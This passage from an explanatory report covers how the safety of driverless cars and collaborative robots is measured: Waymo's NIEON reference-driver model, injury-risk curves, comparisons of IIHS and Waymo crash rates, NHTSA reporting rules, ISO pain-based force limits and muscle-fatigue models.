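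The simplest baseline for response time is a fixed number of seconds. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car should perform at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. Wang and colleagues explain that the regulation includes two driver models to show which collisions such a driver could avoid. One brakes after a set reaction time, and the other adjusts its braking to the level of risk.

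Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, argue that a fixed response time is a poor model of human drivers, because drivers respond faster in more urgent situations and because it is often unclear when to start measuring. In four simulator studies of drivers following a car that braked, average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. The study with the smallest gap and the hardest braking had the shortest average. The starting point can be unclear at a junction, where a driver may see another car for several seconds before it becomes clear that the car will not give way.

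Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built a reference driver called NIEON to deal with both problems. The name stands for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard, and who responds as surprising evidence builds up. To find the response time, Waymo's researchers took these steps:

1. They wrote down what a driver would expect, such as that the car ahead will keep going, and the surprising alternative, that it is braking hard.
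2. On video of real events, they marked the first evidence against the expectation. Brake lights count on an open road, but not when the car ahead is approaching a red light.
3. They marked the point at which the alternative had become certain. For a braking car, they chose the moment when its image in the driver's view is widening by 0.05 radians per second.
4. They took the interval between the two marks as the "ramp-up time" of the surprise.
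5. They fitted a straight line to the drivers' response times and the ramp-up times.

For rear-end conflicts, the line is

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time,

with both times in seconds. If the surprise is instant, the reference driver responds after 0.63 seconds. If it builds up over two seconds, the response takes 1.57 seconds.

This model fits human response times better than a constant does, but only loosely. The line comes from 36 crashes and near-crashes in everyday American driving. The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation in response time. The threshold of 0.05 radians per second is also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers chose it partly to improve the fit. Waymo later used more data to build similar models for other kinds of conflict.

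After the response time, the reference driver brakes, or brakes while swerving left or right. The simulation tries all three and keeps the best result, whereas a human driver must choose one without knowing the outcome.

### Comparing the car with the model

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used NIEON before opening its driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Waymo simulated more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user did something surprising, such as jumping from the back of a parked delivery truck. Of these, 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

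Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other party. The car met Waymo's standard, which required it to do at least as well as NIEON in every group on both the number of collisions and the number of events with a high predicted risk of serious injury. It also had to do so for all vehicles combined, and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined, so good results with other cars could not make up for bad results with cyclists.

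The test's difficulty depends on the constant in the response-time line, which is 0.63 for rear-end conflicts. Lowering this constant is like choosing a quicker driver from the population. Waymo uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. The required response time is therefore partly a policy decision made by the company that has to pass the test.

Waymo also favours scenarios in which a quick version of the model avoids a collision and a slow one does not, because the car and the model would perform alike if collisions were very easy to avoid or unavoidable. The results do not give a crash rate, because the scenarios are selected this way and are not weighted by how often they occur. The scenarios also do not cover every surprise. When Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on its road tests, a quarter involved situations missing from its collection, and it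 added scenarios to cover them.

Even within the test, a quicker reaction did not always lead to fewer collisions. One software update made the car brake earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians, where the previous version had braked lightly and passed close by them. Simulated collisions in that group rose, though the difference was a single collision when measured against NIEON, whose own timing shifted with the car's approach. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, as the car still met the standard.

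### The reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed those of the 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 that had enough evidence, then simulated them with Waymo's system in place of one of the drivers. In 16 cases, the simulated Waymo car had to make an urgent manoeuvre because of what someone else did. They then tested NIEON on the same 16 cases.

| In 16 conflicts | NIEON | Waymo's car |
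|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 10 | 12 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 84% | 93% |

The injury figures come from adding up the predicted probability of a serious injury in each case and comparing the total with that for the original crashes. The 84% reduction therefore reflects both the 62.5% of crashes that NIEON prevented and the lower severity of most of the rest.

Part of the 84% comes from how the car drove before anyone had to react. NIEON inherits the Waymo car's driving up to the moment of conflict, including its speed, and the Waymo car does not break the speed limit. An attentive person who was speeding would have had less time to react and would have hit harder. The 84% therefore overstates the benefit of replacing these drivers with sober, attentive people.

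The comparison between the car and NIEON is also less certain than the percentages make it look, because the two differ by only two collisions. However, Scanlon and colleagues report that the car had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every simulated event. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) republished the study with the same figures through SAE International, an engineering society.

### Newer models and the UN rules

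Marking surprise by hand is slow and depends on the annotator's judgement. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes computing it from how far another road user's behaviour departs from a model's prediction. A car could use such a measure while driving as well as in tests.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulate the whole manoeuvre. Their simulated driver keeps predicting what the other vehicle will do and makes a new plan when enough surprise has accumulated. They tuned the model on two kinds of conflict and tested it unchanged on a third. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of real people's.

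One of the conflicts used for tuning came from *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study in which an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane. Only the car's angle varied. Most people escaped when the car cut steeply across the lane or entered only part of it. At an angle in between, most collided, probably because they could not tell where the car would go and saw no clear way out. The time to collision at the start was always the same, so it could not have predicted this difference.

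Drivers in that study typically reacted 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to steer. They would be judged very poor drivers by a fixed standard of one or two seconds, but many were probably waiting to see which way was safe. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same pattern of stimulus, wait and response, and criticises earlier research for applying general reaction times to different types of conflict.

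Regulators still use a human driver as the baseline. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted what Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global framework for automated driving, made up of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) reported that the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

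The forum passed the same rules under two international agreements, and a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Some countries, including Canada, must first write them into national law.

A manufacturer still has to define "competent and careful" in measurable terms, and a reference driver like NIEON is one way to do so. A regulator who accepts NIEON should consider that Waymo staff developed it and co-wrote the tests of it described above.

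### What an average response time hides

An average response time includes only the people who responded. The third conflict in Schumann and colleagues' paper came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, in which another car turned right at a red light into the participant's lane. In one version, the other car did not slow down. Of the 26 people who faced this version first, about ten percent collided without any noticeable reaction.

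That is two or three people, so the true share among drivers could be anywhere from a few percent to more than a quarter. Schumann and colleagues suggest these people may have been distracted. They have no response time, so the average leaves out the drivers who did worst.

Waymo's line for rear-end conflicts deliberately excludes five of the 60 events its researchers examined because the driver never responded, and 14 because the driver looked away from the road. These exclusions make sense for a model of attentive driving, but the line gives little information about how quickly ordinary drivers respond.

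Average reaction times can also mislead when situations differ. In the Guelph study, people reacted much faster to the car that never slowed than to one that pulled away from the stop line, but they also collided with it more often. The more urgent situation made them react faster but left them less time to escape.

Even in a single situation, the fastest reaction may not be the best. Schumann and colleagues removed the step in their model where the simulated driver accumulates evidence before replanning. This prevented every collision with the car that turned without slowing. But when an oncoming car entered only part of the lane, the simulated driver braked to a standstill, could no longer steer aside, and was usually hit.

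A tester who reports a response time should also report how many people or test runs showed no response, how much time was available, and whether a collision followed.

### From pain to a force limit

In current standards for robots that work beside people, the person's reaction matters most. A collaborative robot is an arm designed to share a workspace with people without a cage. Some contact is likely, so its designers need to know how hard it may touch someone.

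The main evidence comes from a University of Mainz study, which Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) summarise briefly in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The study tested 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults. A device pressed on each point with slowly increasing force, and the participant pressed a button when the pressure became painful. The force and pressure at that moment gave the person's pain threshold.

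In 2016, ISO, the international standards body, used these results and earlier German recommendations in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The specification sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body.

The Mainz study measured only slow, sustained pressure, whereas a robot collision usually starts with a brief impact. ISO/TS 15066 therefore allows at least twice as much force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. Zanella and colleagues say this is consistent with experimental evidence, but the factor did not come from testing the 100 participants.

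In 2025, ISO put the limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. The revised standard now classifies only applications, rather than robots themselves, as collaborative. This makes sense because the same arm may be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, but it can control the arm's speed. ISO/TS 15066 links the two with a simple model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the tissue between them is a spring. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment, the energy stored in the spring equals the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost, which gives

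v = F × √((1/m_R + 1/m_H) / k),

where v is the highest permitted speed, F the force limit, m_R and m_H the effective masses of the robot and the body part, and k the stiffness of the tissue.

Suppose a robot arm has 18 kilograms of moving parts and carries a one-kilogram load. Under the specification, its effective mass is half the moving mass plus the load, or 10 kilograms, and the effective mass of a human forearm is 2 kilograms. For illustration, take a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 160 newtons for sustained contact, or 320 for a brief impact. The permitted speed for a brief impact is then 1.24 metres per second.

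This assumes the forearm can move away. If it is trapped against a table, its effective mass is in practice infinite, and the force reaches 320 newtons at only 0.51 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for sustained contact but does not change the masses in the formula. They recommend calculating the speed for a trapped limb separately.

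The permitted speed also depends on the effective mass and the contact area. In experiments that Zanella and colleagues cite, the rule of counting half the moving mass was often too cautious and made robots needlessly slow. In some arm positions, however, the effective mass can be higher than the rule assumes, so the permitted speed is too high. The force that a pressure limit allows is proportional to the contact area. Doubling the area therefore doubles the permitted speed, while a sharp tool in the gripper reduces the area and so lowers the speed.

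### Pain or injury

Pain normally starts at lower forces than lasting damage, so a limit based on pain leaves a margin of safety. A limit that only prevented serious injury would allow a robot to hurt the same worker many times a day. Researchers can also measure pain in living volunteers, who can stop an experiment when it begins to hurt, but it would be unethical to increase the force until a bone breaks. Before ISO/TS 15066, robotics researchers often borrowed injury thresholds from car-crash research.

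Setting a pain limit requires subjective judgement, which is one objection to using pain as a measure. Two people can report pain at very different pressures, and the same person may do so on different days. Once the limit is set, though, a tester can check a robot against it with a force sensor, without further pain reports.

A more serious problem is that a single limit for each body region does not account for differences between people. Pain studies commonly find that women, on average, report pain at lower pressures than men, so a single limit tends to give women a smaller margin before pain. The Mainz participants were all healthy adults, so their thresholds are also weak evidence for children, older people or anyone with an injury.

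Others object that the limits are too cautious. Pain begins well below the maximum people will tolerate, and slow robots are less useful. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could meet any limit by staying switched off. ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that its values come from limited data and may change. Designers can make a robot faster within the current limits by using lighter arms, rounder surfaces and better estimates of effective mass.

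Later experiments may settle part of this dispute. Zanella and colleagues describe tests in which researchers struck volunteers under controlled conditions instead of pressing on them slowly. Other tests recorded the onset of pain and the most pain people would tolerate, or measured how pressure spreads over a small contact area. Zanella and colleagues prefer such data to the current limits because the data are closer to real collisions and show how much people vary. These results could justify higher limits for some contacts, but a regulator would still have to decide how much pain is acceptable and how many people a limit should protect.

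Better pain thresholds would still miss injuries from a fall, as the fracture figures did in the delivery-robot example. When a robot is much heavier than the body part it hits, the tissue absorbs little of the robot's energy, and the rest can push the person over.

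## Measuring physical damage: injury risk and crash counts

A pain limit is useful where contact should cause no injury. Cars can kill the people they hit, so anyone assessing a self-driving car has to estimate how severe injuries are likely to be. Simulations and path planners do this before a crash by converting a physical quantity into a probability of injury. After crashes, assessors count the crashes and injuries and divide by the distance driven.

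### The Abbreviated Injury Scale

Crash researchers usually grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine publishes. Each injury gets a score of 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximum, meaning untreatable). A person's overall score, the maximum AIS (MAIS), is the score of their worst injury, so someone with four serious injuries has the same MAIS as someone with one. "MAIS 3+" means the person has at least one injury scored 3 or higher.

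American police reports use a different scale, KABCO, on which K stands for a death and A for an incapacitating injury. A "serious" injury in a crash count based on police reports is therefore not quite the same as a serious injury on the AIS. *KABCO-to-MAIS translators* (Wang, 2023) provides conversions between the two scales for NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

### From change of speed to risk of injury

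The usual measure of how severe a crash is for the people inside a car is delta-V, the total change in the car's velocity during the crash. When two cars collide and move off together, the lighter one undergoes the larger change. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates it as

delta-V of one car = impact speed × mass of the other car ÷ combined mass.

Suppose a driverless car weighing 2,400 kilograms runs into the back of a stationary 1,200-kilogram car at 30 mph. The driverless car's delta-V is 10 mph and the small car's is 20 mph.

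An injury-risk curve converts delta-V into a probability. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted such curves to American crashes from 2010 to 2015. They are logistic functions, S-shaped curves that always stay between 0 and 1. For a serious injury or worse, in crashes of all types, the probability is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6.9540 − 0.1637 × D)),

where D is delta-V in miles per hour. The calculation for two speeds is as follows:

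- **At 20 mph**, the exponent is 6.9540 − 3.2740 = 3.6800. Since e^3.6800 is 39.6, p is 1 ÷ 40.6, or 2.5%.
- **At 40 mph**, the exponent is 6.9540 − 6.5480 = 0.4060. Since e^0.4060 is 1.50, p is 1 ÷ 2.50, or 40%.

Doubling the change in speed makes a serious injury about 16 times as likely. The table adds two more speeds. It also gives the risk of death from Wang's curve and from an older formula, (D ÷ 71)^4, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) attributes to Joksch.

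| Delta-V | Serious injury or worse (Wang) | Death (Wang) | Death (older formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 11.5% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 40% | 7.1% | 10.1% |

The two columns for deaths measure slightly different things. Wang's curve gives the risk to one occupant, while *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* describes the older formula as the probability that a two-vehicle collision kills somebody. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) introduces the older formula as a model of severe injury but then calls it the risk of fatal injury. An engineer who used it for serious injuries would get 10% at 40 mph, where Wang's curve gives 40%.

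In the rear-end example, the risk of serious injury is 0.5% for an occupant of the driverless car and 2.5% for an occupant of the small car. If each car holds one person and the two risks are independent, the probability that at least one of them is seriously injured is 2.9%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses a frontal-crash curve for one car and a rear-end-crash curve for the other. With Wang's coefficients for these curves, the risks are 0.5% and 1.2%, and the combined probability falls by nearly half, to 1.6%.

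Simulations produce speeds and positions but no injuries, so these curves are needed to estimate injury risk. The curves also make it possible to credit a car for braking when it cannot avoid a crash. In one of Wang's examples, a safety system reduces delta-V from 40 to 25 mph, and an occupant's risk of death drops from 7% to less than 1%.

### What the curve averages over

Delta-V is the only input to Wang's curves, so each probability is an average over everyone in the sample. At the same delta-V, a frail 80-year-old gets the same probability as a healthy 25-year-old, and a belted driver gets the same probability as an unbelted rear passenger.

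Body size and seating position affect the risk too. TRL's *PPR2048 Equitable Occupant Protection Report* cites several studies in which women were more likely than men to suffer death or serious injury after adjustment for crash severity. Women are shorter on average and tend to sit further forward. Those studies did not include recent car designs, but TRL also cites an analysis of American crashes from 1998 to 2015 in which women still had a higher risk of moderate or worse injuries after controls for vehicle and crash differences. A single risk curve for both sexes will tend to understate the risk to women and overstate the risk to men.

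The sample also combines small cars with vans, light trucks and sport utility vehicles. It includes only injuries in vehicles up to ten years old, from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Wang dropped about 65% of the occupants because their injury score or delta-V was missing, and made no correction for this. Rollovers and sideswipes, for example, often have no usable delta-V, so the missing cases were not random. Wang warns that the curves may not apply to older vehicles or a very different mix of crashes.

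The curves become unreliable at high speeds, where there are few crashes to fit them to. Above about 56 mph, Wang's curve for "any injury" drops below the curve for "moderate injury or worse", which is impossible because the first category includes the second. The rear-end curves have the same fault starting at a lower speed, so *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses the rear-end curve for any injury only up to 85 km/h (about 53 mph).

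People outside the car need a different injury risk curve. If a two-tonne car hits a cyclist at 60 km/h (37 mph), and rider and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the car's delta-V is only about 1.6 mph. Wang's curve would put the risk of serious injury inside the car at about 0.1%. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) estimates from German crash data that the cyclist's risk of severe or fatal injury is almost 80% at that speed and above 20% at 20 km/h. When one car hits another at 60 km/h, the same paper puts the risk to people in the struck car at about 30% if the impact is on the cabin and less than 20% if it is on the front or back.

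### The insurance institute's crash count

Once driverless cars are in service, researchers can count real crashes. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, under its Standing General Order. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used these reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, and covers July 2021 to December 2024. They took these steps:

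1. They merged duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place, and two more with inadequate descriptions. This left 736 crashes.
3. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The answer was "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They counted both, which made 159 crashes, or 22%.
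4. They selected the 64 of these crashes that involved a Waymo car with no human driver, and divided them by the roughly 50 million miles that such cars had driven.
5. They calculated the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas, who drove about 222 billion miles. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate compared |
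|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving one vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

Some of these rates come from very few crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice and were in three crashes with cyclists. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers' rate, but this is based on only two Waymo crashes.

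The injury rate includes 14 Waymo crashes and leaves out seven in which nobody knew whether there was an injury. If all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be 0.42 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate.

Some of the remaining difference arises because driverless cars often travel empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias but accept that it may also be a real benefit, since an empty car puts fewer people at risk. They add that the benefit would shrink or disappear if robotaxis added enough traffic.

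The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so a driverless car could beat their average and still do worse than the attentive driver that Waymo's NIEON model represents. Teoh and colleagues say that a driverless car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

The study is more independent than Waymo's own research, but it relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Teoh and Kidd have also co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

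### Waymo's own figures

On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The 95% reduction corresponds to about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

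These percentages are higher than the institute's 68% mainly because they cover more serious outcomes. The 68% includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's early results show the same pattern. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 85% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles.

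For injury crashes, the institute's 81% and Waymo's 82% look like close agreement, but the rates behind them are very different.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | All driverless miles to June 2026 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |
| Which Waymo crashes count | Those a reasonable person would report to the police | Those with any alleged injury |
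| Which human crashes count | Police-reported | Police-reported, plus an estimate of unreported ones |
| Where the human drivers were | Whole urban areas | The same areas as Waymo's cars, weighted by Waymo's mileage |

Waymo's method counts more crashes than Teoh and colleagues' method, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. For its own cars, Waymo includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues often left out, such as when somebody complained of pain but left the scene. For human drivers, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and it gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most.

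Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate for human drivers in Phoenix falls from 1.95 to 1.33 per million miles, the same as in the institute's study. In Los Angeles it falls to 1.69, close to the institute's 1.73. In San Francisco it falls from 6.71 to 4.56, still far above the institute's 1.27. This remaining difference comes from location, because the institute's San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars have driven mostly on denser and riskier streets.

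Waymo's weighting by location is fairer in principle, because a car that works downtown should be compared with a downtown benchmark. The allowance for unreported crashes is less certain, because it is a national estimate and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location. Without the allowance, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the conclusion that its cars injure people less often does not depend on it.

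Rates from the two sets should not be compared with each other. Waymo's injury rate for its cars is 55% below the institute's rate for human drivers, and the institute's rate for Waymo's cars is 93% below Waymo's rate for human drivers. Neither percentage means much, because each applies one rule to the cars and another to human drivers.

Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles causes a similar error. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as either driver, yet it would look twice as bad compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo calculates that the American rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Both Waymo and the institute count crashed vehicles.

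The human benchmark can also change when human driving does not. Waymo gave a human injury rate of 7.47 for San Francisco in an earlier version of its page, which covered 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, and 6.71 in the later version. The rate probably fell because Waymo's service had spread to quieter streets, which lowers the weighted average. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% in both versions, while the reduction in serious ones rose from 92% to 95%.

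Waymo's 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person. This estimate also assumes that an average human driver would otherwise have driven all of those miles. Some might not have been driven, such as those a robotaxi covers empty on the way to its next passenger.

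Waymo's reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so this is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

### How reporting rules change the result

Kusano and colleagues cite a national estimate that 60% of human drivers' crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are not reported to police. The sensors on Waymo's cars detect almost every contact, and the company is legally required to report most of them. Comparing raw crash counts therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

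The institute's data allow three different comparisons with the same human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles.

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those judged "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those judged "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

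The count depends on judging which crashes a reasonable person would report. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the company reports and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They conclude that their judgements were consistent and that their count was, if anything, too high. The consistency is clear, but the second claim is doubtful, because by these percentages the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted.

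Kusano and colleagues avoided this judgement by counting only Waymo crashes with a police report, which gave the 55% reduction. This method has the opposite problem, because a minor collision that two human drivers would settle between themselves may lead to a police report when one of the cars has no driver.

No rule works well for the most minor contacts. Kusano and colleagues had two human benchmarks for crashes with any damage or injury in San Francisco. One was 10.5 crashes per million miles, based on police records adjusted for unreported crashes. The other was 64.9, from a study that recorded ride-hailing cars with sensors. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. It says that nobody can yet estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty.

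The US reporting rule itself changed in 2025. Earlier versions of the order covered damage of any amount, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park could count as a crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, has two levels for cars with automated driving:

- **Within five days**, companies must report a crash that causes a death or a trip to hospital, deploys an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
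- **By the middle of the following month**, they must report other crashes with expected property damage of more than $1,000. Below that amount, they must report only if the automated car was the only vehicle in the crash or struck another vehicle or object.

The new rule mostly removes minor crashes in which somebody else hits a driverless car. These were common, since the automated car was stationary in 429 of the institute's 736 crashes. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 is therefore not evidence of safer driving. As the order is worded, a company does not appear to have to report a crash in which another car bumps its stationary vehicle and gives someone a sore neck, if nobody goes to hospital and the damage is under $1,000. Waymo, however, says that companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury.

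The $1,000 threshold is similar to the one for human drivers in California and Texas, though Arizona's was $300 during the institute's study. But the same bump costs more to repair on a driverless car, which has expensive sensors in exposed places. A knock that scratches an ordinary bumper can break a sensor, which takes the damage over the threshold. It may also leave the car unable to drive, so that it needs a tow and a report within five days. For this reason, Teoh and colleagues did not use repair cost or towing alone to decide which crashes to count.

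According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency will keep the order unchanged for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation. It regards the order as an early warning of defects and has found that reports of minor bumps seldom help its investigations. Keeping the order as it is makes sense for finding defects, but researchers who want crash rates must use a database that wasn't designed to measure them.

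### Mileage from other companies

A crash rate also depends on mileage, which US law does not require companies to report nationally. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for Zoox or Cruise. Of the 159 crashes that a person might have reported, Zoox had 10 and Cruise, which stopped its driverless service after a collision with a pedestrian in 2023, had 50.

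The share of crashes serious enough to report was 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo. This share can't replace a rate, because a company can have a high share by having either many serious crashes or few minor ones.

IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system cannot support continuous monitoring if driverless services expand widely. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and location, and to separate miles driven with a human supervisor from miles driven without one. As long as publication is voluntary, companies with poor crash records have the least reason to disclose their mileage.

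## Measuring stamina: fatigue, wear and remaining reserves

Crash counts, injury curves and pain limits measure each event separately, but some harm builds up from events that do no damage individually. Holding a heavy tool overhead for ten seconds hurts almost nobody, but doing it all morning can strain a shoulder.

A limit on each event misses accumulated fatigue because it doesn't account for what came before. In *A Selective Muscle Fatigue Management Approach to Ergonomic Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied people polishing an object held by a robot, with a force of 40 newtons. A force sensor would show 40 newtons whether someone pushed upwards or downwards, but the researchers estimated that someone pushing upwards, with the arm in the best position, would reach the fatigue limit in 29 seconds, while someone pushing downwards, with gravity helping,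 would take 15 minutes.

A stamina metric tracks a reserve that drains under load and refills during rest, whereas a running total of harm or cost only goes up. Two workers who have lifted the same boxes have the same total, but the one who took breaks has more stamina left.

### A fatigue equation

The equation behind those estimates comes from an earlier system. Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2018), in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, built a robot that sawed wood and polished surfaces with a person. At first, the robot followed the person's lead and learned the movement. Electrodes on the skin measured the activity of two shoulder muscles, and when the estimated fatigue of either reached 30%, the robot took over the heavy part of the job. During sawing, average muscle activity then fell from 19% of its maximum to 6%. Only four people, all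 men, took part.

The fatigue index V runs from 0 (fresh) to 1 (exhausted) and changes at these rates:

- **Working:** dV/dt = (1 − V) × A ÷ C
- **Resting:** dV/dt = −V × R ÷ C

Here A is the muscle's activity as a share of its maximum, C is its capacity and R is a recovery rate, which the researchers set at 0.5. Activity below 10% counts as rest.

C is calculated from how long each person could hold a steady effort before it became too uncomfortable. For a time of T seconds, C = A × T ÷ 4.96, where 4.96 comes from treating an index of 99.3% as exhaustion. The size of the reserve therefore depends on reported discomfort, which is a reaction metric.

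Suppose a worker can hold 20% effort for 992 seconds, so that C is 40. The worker saws at 20% effort for a minute at a time, then rests for either 20 or 60 seconds. Each minute of work multiplies the unused part of the reserve, 1 − V, by e^(−0.2 × 60 ÷ 40) = 0.74. A rest of 20 seconds multiplies V by e^(−0.5 × 20 ÷ 40) = 0.78, and a rest of 60 seconds multiplies it by 0.47.

| Round | After work (20 s rests) | After rest | After work (60 s rests) | After rest |
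|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 20% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 41% | 32% | 35% | 17% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 38% | 18% |
| 4 | 54% | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| Many | 61% | 48% | 40% | 19% |

Every minute of work is identical, so a limit on effort would treat them all alike. The index keeps rising at first because the rests are too short to undo the effect of the work. Under the 30% limit, the robot would step in during the second minute on either schedule. Peternel, Fang and colleagues set the limit at 70% in a later drilling experiment, and at that limit the robot would never step in for this worker.

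The percentages are easy to misread as the share of endurance time used. If this worker sawed without a break, the index would pass 30% after 71 seconds and 70% after four minutes, although the worker could keep going for more than 16 minutes. About three-quarters of the endurance time is still left at "70% fatigue".

The recovery half of the equation has less evidence to support it. The researchers chose a cautious value for R instead of measuring it. Someone who held a 9% effort all day would count as resting. Because C also appears in the recovery formula, the formula gives a person with twice the endurance twice the recovery time, though the researchers did not observe this.

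*Tired Actor* (2026), a paper on animated characters that get tired, describes more detailed models that divide a muscle's motor units into active, fatigued and resting ones. Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues used a less precise model because they could calibrate it quickly.

### Estimating tiredness from sensors

When a muscle holds a constant force, its electrical signal grows stronger and shifts to lower frequencies as the muscle tires. These changes are a poor measure of fatigue when the effort varies. Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues tried using them for sawing and got inconsistent results, so they added up effort over time instead.

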